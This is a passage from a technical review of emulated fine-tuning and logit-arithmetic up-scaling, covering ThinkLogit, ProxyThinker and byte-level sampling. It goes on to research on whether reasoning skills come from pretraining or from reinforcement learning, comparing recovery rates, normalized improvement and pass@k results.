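The improvement over SimpleRL-7B was smallest on the two sets of contest problems and largest on Minerva, whose undergraduate science problems may require more factual knowledge. That fits the 2023 view, but six benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and the two smallest, AIME24 with 30 problems and AMC23 with 40, are unreliable. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 0.8-point improvement there amounts to about a quarter of a problem. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over 32 runs, which reduces the randomness from sampling but not from the choice of problems. SimpleRL-14B even scored slightly below SimpleRL-7B on AIME24.

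The recovery rates also compare models that generated text in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues scored the base models on a single run in which each model always chose its most probable token, but they sampled randomly from all the other models. If random sampling would have lowered the base models' scores, as it often does, the published recovery rates are too low. Normalized improvement avoids this problem because it doesn't use the base model's score.

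### A 1.5B model that reasons at length

ThinkLogit tests a bigger difference in size. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) guided the 32B Qwen2.5 base model with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek had trained this small model on long solutions from its R1 model, which often include checks and corrections of earlier steps. The 32B model rarely produces these unaided. With the delta, it began to use words associated with checking and backtracking, and its average score over six benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 42.5.

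DeepSeek also made a 32B version, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which averaged 60.2. The recovery rate is therefore about 30%. The individual results, calculated from the published scores, are:

| | Recovery rate | Normalized improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 41% | 2% |
| AIME24 | 25% | 21% |
| MATH, hardest level | 38% | 31% |
| AMC23 | 25% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21% | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 26% | 48% |

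The normalized scores for programming and science look respectable mostly because of the 32B base model rather than the delta. On LiveCodeBench, the hybrid scored 17.9 points above the 1.5B model, but the base model alone scored 12.1 points above it. On AIME25, the base model scored far below the 1.5B model, and adding the delta did little more than close that gap. Reporting only one of the two measures would make the method look good on some benchmarks and bad on others for reasons unrelated to transfer.

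Part of the shortfall may arise because the two base models differ in pretraining data as well as size. DeepSeek built the 1.5B model on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialized in mathematics, whereas the 32B base is a general model.

A larger guide helped a great deal. With a delta from the 7B version of R1-Distill, the 32B model scored 35.8% on AIME24, up from 22.5% with the smaller guide, and the recovery rate rose from 25% to 68%. On AMC23, the recovery rate rose from 25% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues do not give the 7B model's own scores, so it is unclear whether the hybrid did better than that model.

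They also tried a delta on a large model that had already learned to reason at length. The delta came from DeepScaleR, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning. That training raised the small model's AIME24 score from 16.2% to 30.0%, but adding the delta to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised its score only from 45.8% to 47.5%. On AIME25, the small model gained 5.0 points and the large one 2.9. The large model may already have had most of the habits that the small one gained.

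Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which the hybrid's reasoning breaks down:

- **Missing an insight.** One geometry problem becomes easy once the solver recognizes that a family of line segments traces out a curve. The hybrid set up the equations correctly but missed this, and rephrased the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing.
- **Contradicting a correct result.** In a game where players remove one or four tokens from a pile, the hybrid correctly found that 21 tokens is a winning position, then listed it among the losing ones. The error hid a simple repeating pattern. The hybrid went back to working through the positions one by one until it ran out of space.
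- **Keeping a wrong assumption.** In a puzzle about filling a grid with digits, the hybrid assumed that no digits carry over in a sum. This led to the equation 18 = 9. It did not drop the assumption, and spent the rest of its answer rechecking the example in the question.

In all three cases, the text reads like careful reasoning but makes no progress. The delta can raise the probability of "Wait" at a suitable point, but the next steps depend on whether the large base model can find the missing idea. The delta also reflects the small model's own limits, for the reasons given in the section on sampling token by token. These are selected examples, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how common each failure is.

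### A better small model can have a worse delta

Improving the small tuned model can make the hybrid worse, so deltas do not transfer perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found this on AMC23, where the 32B model scored 57.2% with no delta and 62.2% with the original 1.5B delta. They trained the 1.5B model further in two ways, both of which made it a better reasoner. Training it on its own correct solutions lowered the hybrid's score to 55.6%, and training it on the 32B model's correct solutions lowered the hybrid's score to 44.7%.

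Training the small model on cases where only one of the two models was right did help. In each pair, the correct solution was the preferred example and the wrong one was the rejected example, whether the correct one was the 32B model's short solution or the 1.5B model's long one. The hybrid's score rose to 63.7%, and it gained 3.2 points on the hardest MATH problems, although it lost 1.7 points on programming. The small model had to learn to correct the particular large model it was guiding, which would be unnecessary if one delta suited every base model.

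The kind of fine-tuning can matter too. Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyThinker*, extended up-scaling to models that answer questions about images. They tuned a 2B model on 15,000 spatial reasoning problems in two ways, once by supervised learning and once by reinforcement learning, then gave each delta half its usual weight and added it to a 7B base model. The scores are for CV-Bench, which tests counting, position, depth and distance:

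| | 2B model alone | 7B base with its delta |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 25.1 | 62.7 |
| Supervised | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 66.3 |

The supervised 2B model was the better of the two, but its delta did not improve the 7B model. Xiao and colleagues believe that models learn general habits of reasoning from reinforcement learning, and that these are easier to transfer. This is a single comparison on one benchmark, so it can't show that the same holds for chat models, most of which have had some supervised training.

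The gains were less consistent with larger models. OpenVLThinker-7B scored 25.3% on MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams, only 0.2 points more than the model it was fine-tuned from. Its delta raised a 32B model's score by 2.4 points, to 40.8%, but lowered a 72B model's by 1.9 points. On MMMU, a benchmark that requires more subject knowledge, none of the deltas made a clear difference. That agrees with the 2023 view that a small model's fine-tuning adds little knowledge to a larger one.

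### Models with different vocabularies

The arithmetic requires the small pair to have the same vocabulary as the large base model, and nearly all pairs so far have. Zhang and colleagues combined models with different vocabularies by matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen guide improved models from three other developers on MATH500, by up to 25.9 points. These models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether a delta can replace ordinary tuning.

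Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a more exact solution in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. Computers store all text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so bytes can serve as a vocabulary that every model shares. To find the next-byte probabilities after "hypot", their program lists the valid token sequences that spell out "hypot", including sequences whose last token extends past the "t". It groups the sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. It can then add and subtract the log-probabilities of different models one byte at a time instead of one token at a time.

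They used this to apply the tuning of OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo-2-1B tuned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On math and general knowledge, the hybrid did far better than either model alone. Much of the MMLU gain probably came from learning to reason through a question and state an answer, since the base model's score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of the knowledge still had to come from Llama, because the tuned 1B model scored only 35.2%.

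On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to general requests, using a base model eight times as large did not improve on the small tuned model. Hayase and colleagues did not compare the hybrid with a directly tuned 8B model. If that model would score above 33.5%, however, the normalized improvement is zero whatever its exact score. Up-scaling improved knowledge and reasoning but not general helpfulness, which is a stronger version of the 2023 pattern. The two model families had different pretraining data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

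### Down-scaling since 2023

All of these experiments test up-scaling, which is useful in practice. Most later training methods also use up-scaling. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines an 8B Qwen3 base model with the delta from a 4B pair, then trains the 8B model to imitate this hybrid. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a small pair's delta as a reward while training the larger model on text it generates. Both methods remove the need to run three models after training.

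There appears to be no published repetition of the 2023 down-scaling experiment. The closest later work is *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), which considers how to train a small student from a large reinforcement-learned teacher. The default reward is the teacher's log-probability minus that of the student's base model. This can be split into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi^{\text{student}}_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi^{\text{teacher}}_{\text{base}}} + \log\frac{\pi^{\text{teacher}}_{\text{base}}}{\pi^{\text{student}}_{\text{base}}}$$

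The first part is the large pair's behavior delta. The second is the difference between the two base models, which includes knowledge that the student may lack the capacity to store. The paper recommends removing the second part, which requires also running the teacher's base model. The result is the same combination as in down-scaling, but the method changes the student's parameters, so the student can adapt to the delta in ways that a hybrid of fixed models cannot.

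The lack of down-scaling tests matters because up-scaling results fit two explanations of why larger deltas work better. Larger models may learn more from fine-tuning, as Mitchell and colleagues concluded about helpfulness, or a delta may lose less of its effect when the two models are closer in size. Under either explanation, a 14B delta should beat a 7B delta on a 32B base model.

Testing the missing combinations in the table of Qwen averages could help distinguish these explanations. If larger models learn more from fine-tuning and their deltas transfer well, a 7B base model with the 32B delta should score higher than SimpleRL-7B, which averages 50.9. If the difference in size hurts performance, it should score lower. A score near 50.9 would be ambiguous, because the two effects could cancel. All the models needed are public, and the experiment would require no training.

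## Whether a capability can be assigned to one stage of training

Crediting factuality to pretraining and helpfulness to fine-tuning assumes that each stage contributes separately, which is false for some skills. For those skills, the four scores in the grid of pretraining and fine-tuning sizes support opposite conclusions about which stage is responsible, depending on which stage one imagines scaling up first.

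### Skills that need both stages and skills that need only one

Suppose a skill appears only when a large base model has had large-scale fine-tuning. With invented scores out of 100, the grid looks like this:

| | Small fine-tuning | Large fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pretraining** | 10 | 10 |
| **Large pretraining** | 10 | 70 |

Neither hybrid does better than the small chat model. Someone who enlarges pretraining first sees no gain until they also enlarge fine-tuning, which adds 60 points, so they credit fine-tuning with the whole gain. If they enlarge fine-tuning first, they credit pretraining instead.

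Now suppose that enlarging either stage is enough:

| | Small fine-tuning | Large fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pretraining** | 10 | 70 |
| **Large pretraining** | 70 | 70 |

Both hybrids match the large chat model. Whichever stage grows first brings the full 60 points, and the other adds nothing.

The Shapley value from game theory averages each stage's contribution over the two orders. It gives each stage 30 points in both grids, and also when both hybrids score 40 and the effects add. A developer therefore can't tell from a single percentage for each stage whether enlarging one stage alone would be useless or sufficient. The sum of the two hybrids' normalized scores does distinguish the cases, since it is 0 for the first grid, 2 for the second and 1 for the additive case.

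EFT is poorly suited to confirming the first pattern, because both hybrids also score low when the delta transfers badly. Bad transfer can't produce the second pattern, but a test that is too easy can.

### Where a model learned a skill and what more scale would change

The grid also doesn't show at which stage of training a model learned something. Base models of 7B and 70B parameters both learn English grammar in pretraining, and the larger one is hardly better at it. EFT would therefore measure almost no effect of pretraining scale on grammar, even though neither model could write a sentence without pretraining. Likewise, models of both sizes can learn from fine-tuning to stop once they have answered, so EFT may measure no effect of fine-tuning scale on this habit even though it comes from fine-tuning.

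Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) estimates only what would change if one stage used a bigger model. To find out where a capability came from, researchers have to train models with and without its possible sources.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, did this with a toy skill. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first fine-tuned small open models on different worked examples, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. Qwen3-1.7B then solved these shares of the test problems in a single attempt:

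| | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taught F alone** | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
| **Taught F and G separately** | 0% | 45.2% | 98.8% |

The first two columns form a grid in which both factors were needed. Reinforcement learning was also necessary, since the model that ended at 45.2% started at 6.4%. The pattern is weaker with 300 combined examples because those examples also demonstrate G.

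The result depended on the model as well as the data. Gemma-3-1B, taught both operations but shown no combined examples, rose from 0% to 47.6% with reinforcement learning, while Qwen3-1.7B stayed at 0%. According to its training logs, Gemma improved because it could already solve 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reward. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on the state of the model it starts from. However, Qu did all of this training on models that other groups had already pretrained, so in EFT's terms it all counts as fine-tuning.

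### Controlling pretraining as well

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100M-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems. A program generates a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then words it as a story about a subject such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. A solution counts as correct only if every step matches the graph, which excludes right answers reached through wrong steps.

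In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and the researchers varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning. They measured pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@128, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. On problems as difficult as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on harder problems. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not have this effect.

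The second experiment varied pretraining instead. In pretraining, all models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one story setting, but few or no problems in a second setting, and only ones with two operations. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems in the second setting. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

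The difference between these models must come from pretraining, because nothing else differed. But their pretraining text included only the simplest problems in the second setting, so the long solutions presumably also needed reinforcement learning. A developer who looked only at the fine-tuning data would attribute the skill to fine-tuning, although it depended on 1% of the pretraining text.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested mid-training, a stage that many developers now place between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but uses data closer to the reinforcement learning problems. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. This third stage complicates any two-way division. EFT counts everything learned before the chosen base checkpoint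 as pretraining, including anything learned in mid-training if the developer's "base" model has already had it.

### How much reinforcement learning adds depends on pretraining

Models of 100M parameters can't show what happens as training grows. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, filled in a larger grid using chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5M to 1B parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible play and used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Their 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning fit the formula

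$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is pass@1, $L$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount.

Each tenfold increase in $C$ adds $g(N,T)$ to the score. Because $g$ depends on pretraining, reinforcement learning makes no fixed contribution. If $g$ were 5 points for a briefly pretrained model and 8 for a longer-trained one (invented numbers), the interaction would be the difference, 3 points for each tenfold increase in $C$. In the experiments, $g$ rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and model size had a weaker effect. The same pattern appeared when a 1B language model was tested on mathematics, across checkpoints from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

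This relation held on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy ones, the strongest models already scored close to perfect and had less to gain, which pushes the results toward the either-suffices pattern. The results also depended on the number of attempts allowed. Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but for the larger models it left pass@16 nearly flat, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16. Two researchers could disagree about which stage matters for chess puzzles because one allows a single attempt and the other allows sixteen.

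### Skills that a short fine-tuning stage cannot add

If a base model lacks a basic skill, fine-tuning may have nothing to build on. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for such gaps in 64 models of 1.3B to 8B parameters, each pretrained on one or two trillion tokens. One test gives three people's birth years, then names three more people and says whose birth year each of them shares. The model must complete a sentence with the birth year of someone from the second group, without writing any intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

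Almost every model stayed within five points of that. The 8B Transformers reached about 50%, but mostly lost this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. In a short prompt, the models retrieved a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time, so the difficulty came from the extra step.

Allen-Zhu argues that a short post-training stage can't easily supply what pretraining left out. The evidence comes from earlier work in the same series, where fine-tuning did not teach models pretrained only on error-free math solutions to correct mistakes, even when it adjusted every parameter, unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu calls training of that length continued pretraining. This makes the claim partly a matter of definition, because a fine-tuning run long enough to succeed no longer counts as fine-tuning. The birth-year test shows what pretraining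 left out, but its 64 models had no post-training, so it doesn't test whether fine-tuning could add it.

The either-suffices pattern could arise on the same test. A larger base model might learn to do both steps internally, or fine-tuning could teach a smaller one to write down whose birth year it needs, which turns the question into two lookups it can already do. A benchmark that scores only the final year would not distinguish between these solutions.

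### Reachable scores and cheap ones

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the question of where a skill came from with one about information. It defines the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

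The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters, and its length includes all of these. On the math benchmark GSM8K, pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.

A comparison of Olmo3-7B checkpoints on GSM8K suggests that pretraining made high scores reachable and post-training shortened the program needed to reach them. The best score anyone could get from the model was 1.1% with randomly initialized parameters and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% with the pretrained model took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to the score.

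SmolLM3, a 3B model, fits this summary less well. Post-training raised its best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints. The pretrained model's GSM8K score levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 6 gigabytes, so a program of that length could contain the entire post-trained model and ignore the pretrained one. This means 82.8% was formally reachable before post-training, and even without pretraining. Whether a score is reachable is informative only when the program is much shorter than the model, as it was for Olmo3-7B.

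Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included the GSM8K and IFEval training data, so some of the reduction in program length may come from training on the same kinds of question. The researchers added two other tasks to check for this. All the lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program.

A statistical comparison of released models is also consistent with the view that fine-tuning adds little general knowledge. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of post-trained models to estimate the 98th percentile of benchmark scores at each level of pretraining compute. Base models were already close to that ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, but far below it on IFEval and difficult math problems. Between 2024 and early 2025, the ceiling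 for math at a given level of compute rose, while the ceilings for four other benchmarks stayed nearly constant. The comparison doesn't isolate fine-tuning scale, because each model went through both stages at the same size. Base models may also fail IFEval partly because they need a different prompt.

### Creating abilities or sharpening them

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) calls the two positions the sharpening view (it only strengthens abilities the model already has) and the creation view (it adds new ones). If the sharpening view is correct, reasoning skills come from pretraining even when they become visible only after fine-tuning.

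Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions tuned by reinforcement learning, including the SimpleRL-Zoo models that supplied the deltas for RAST. The tuned models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

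The base models' correct answers do not seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to six problems from the AIME24 competition that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for five. The base model also gave high probability to the tuned model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

Distillation, or fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Fine-tuning can evidently extend what a model can solve, but the new patterns came from DeepSeek-R1, so an ability that one model gains in fine-tuning may have originated in another model's pretraining. The same may be true of Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

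The main evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, a longer training recipe with periodic resets of the reference model and a wide range of tasks. It reportedly increases the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts. Short runs can't rule out such a gain from longer training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a tuned model solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while its base model solved 20. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result, but they note that they had not tried the ProRL recipe.

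Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training Qwen3-14B on math problems raised some scores and lowered others. On the planning task BoxNet, the tuned model solved 9.9% of problems in a single attempt, up from 3.8%, and 51% within 1,024 attempts, up from 34%. On AIME24, the share solved in a single attempt rose, but the share solved within 1,024 attempts fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

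Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model can solve more problems without gaining any new strategy. If the base model picks a valid strategy for some problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the probability of picking that strategy to 1%, success within 1,024 attempts is almost certain, so the problem looks newly solvable. Lowering the probability of another strategy from 1% to 0.01% has the opposite effect. They also compared the strategies that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after tuning. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the tuned model's responses used a strategy that was absent from 16 base-model responses. Sixteen responses are too few to establish that the base model never used that strategy.

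The dispute therefore depends on a threshold. The identity behind the behavior delta shows that every fine-tuned model is a reweighted version of its base model, and an ordinary language model gives every possible answer some probability. The claim that an ability "was already there" is thus true of anything a model can write, unless one limits the number of attempts. Shen and colleagues treat a correct chess move as a discovery if it started with a probability below 5% and training brought it into the model's top three. A move that rose into the top three from 4% would count as a discovery, but the model could already find it by the standard of Yue and colleagues, because it would have turned up about once in 25 attempts before training.

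The answer also depends on the training pipeline, according to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models. In Qu's summary, reinforcement learning tends to sharpen a model when it follows supervised fine-tuning, but can also raise success over many attempts when applied directly to a base model. Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens, pretraining isn't solely responsible for the result, because a strategy that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts is of little practical use until fine-tuning makes it common. *Select and Improve* (2026) observed no new reasoning patterns from reinforcement learning, but found that selecting among patterns in the pretraining data was the largest source of improvement.

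### What each method can be used for

The methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed, and the most tightly controlled experiments are the furthest from the models people use.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost | Released models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFT | Model size in one stage | Model size in the other | No training, but three models run for each answer | Yes, if base and tuned versions are open and share a vocabulary |
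| Controlled training from scratch | Data or compute in each stage | Architecture and the other stage's recipe | Many full training runs, so the models are usually small | No |
| Controlled tuning, as in Qu's experiment | Skills taught before reinforcement learning | Base model and reinforcement learning | Several short training runs | Yes, if the base model is open |
| Comparing success over many attempts | Whether the model has had reinforcement learning | Base model | Hundreds or thousands of answers per problem | Yes, if both versions are open |
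| Task complexity | Length of the adapting program | Model checkpoint and task | Many adaptation runs per checkpoint | Yes, if the parameters are open |
| Statistical ceilings | Pretraining compute | Benchmark and scoring only | Testing thousands of models | Yes |

Training from scratch gives the clearest causal evidence, but a single 8B run on a trillion tokens cost Allen-Zhu about $100,000, and a full grid needs several runs. EFT avoids that cost by using models that developers have already trained, so its results may also reflect differences other than scale between the small and large models.

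Combining the two approaches would test EFT against a known answer. Researchers could pretrain a small and a large model on the same text, introducing one set of invented facts only in pretraining and another only in fine-tuning. If EFT separates the stages as intended, adding the large pair's delta to the small base model should supply the facts from fine-tuning and none of the pretraining facts that only the large model retained.
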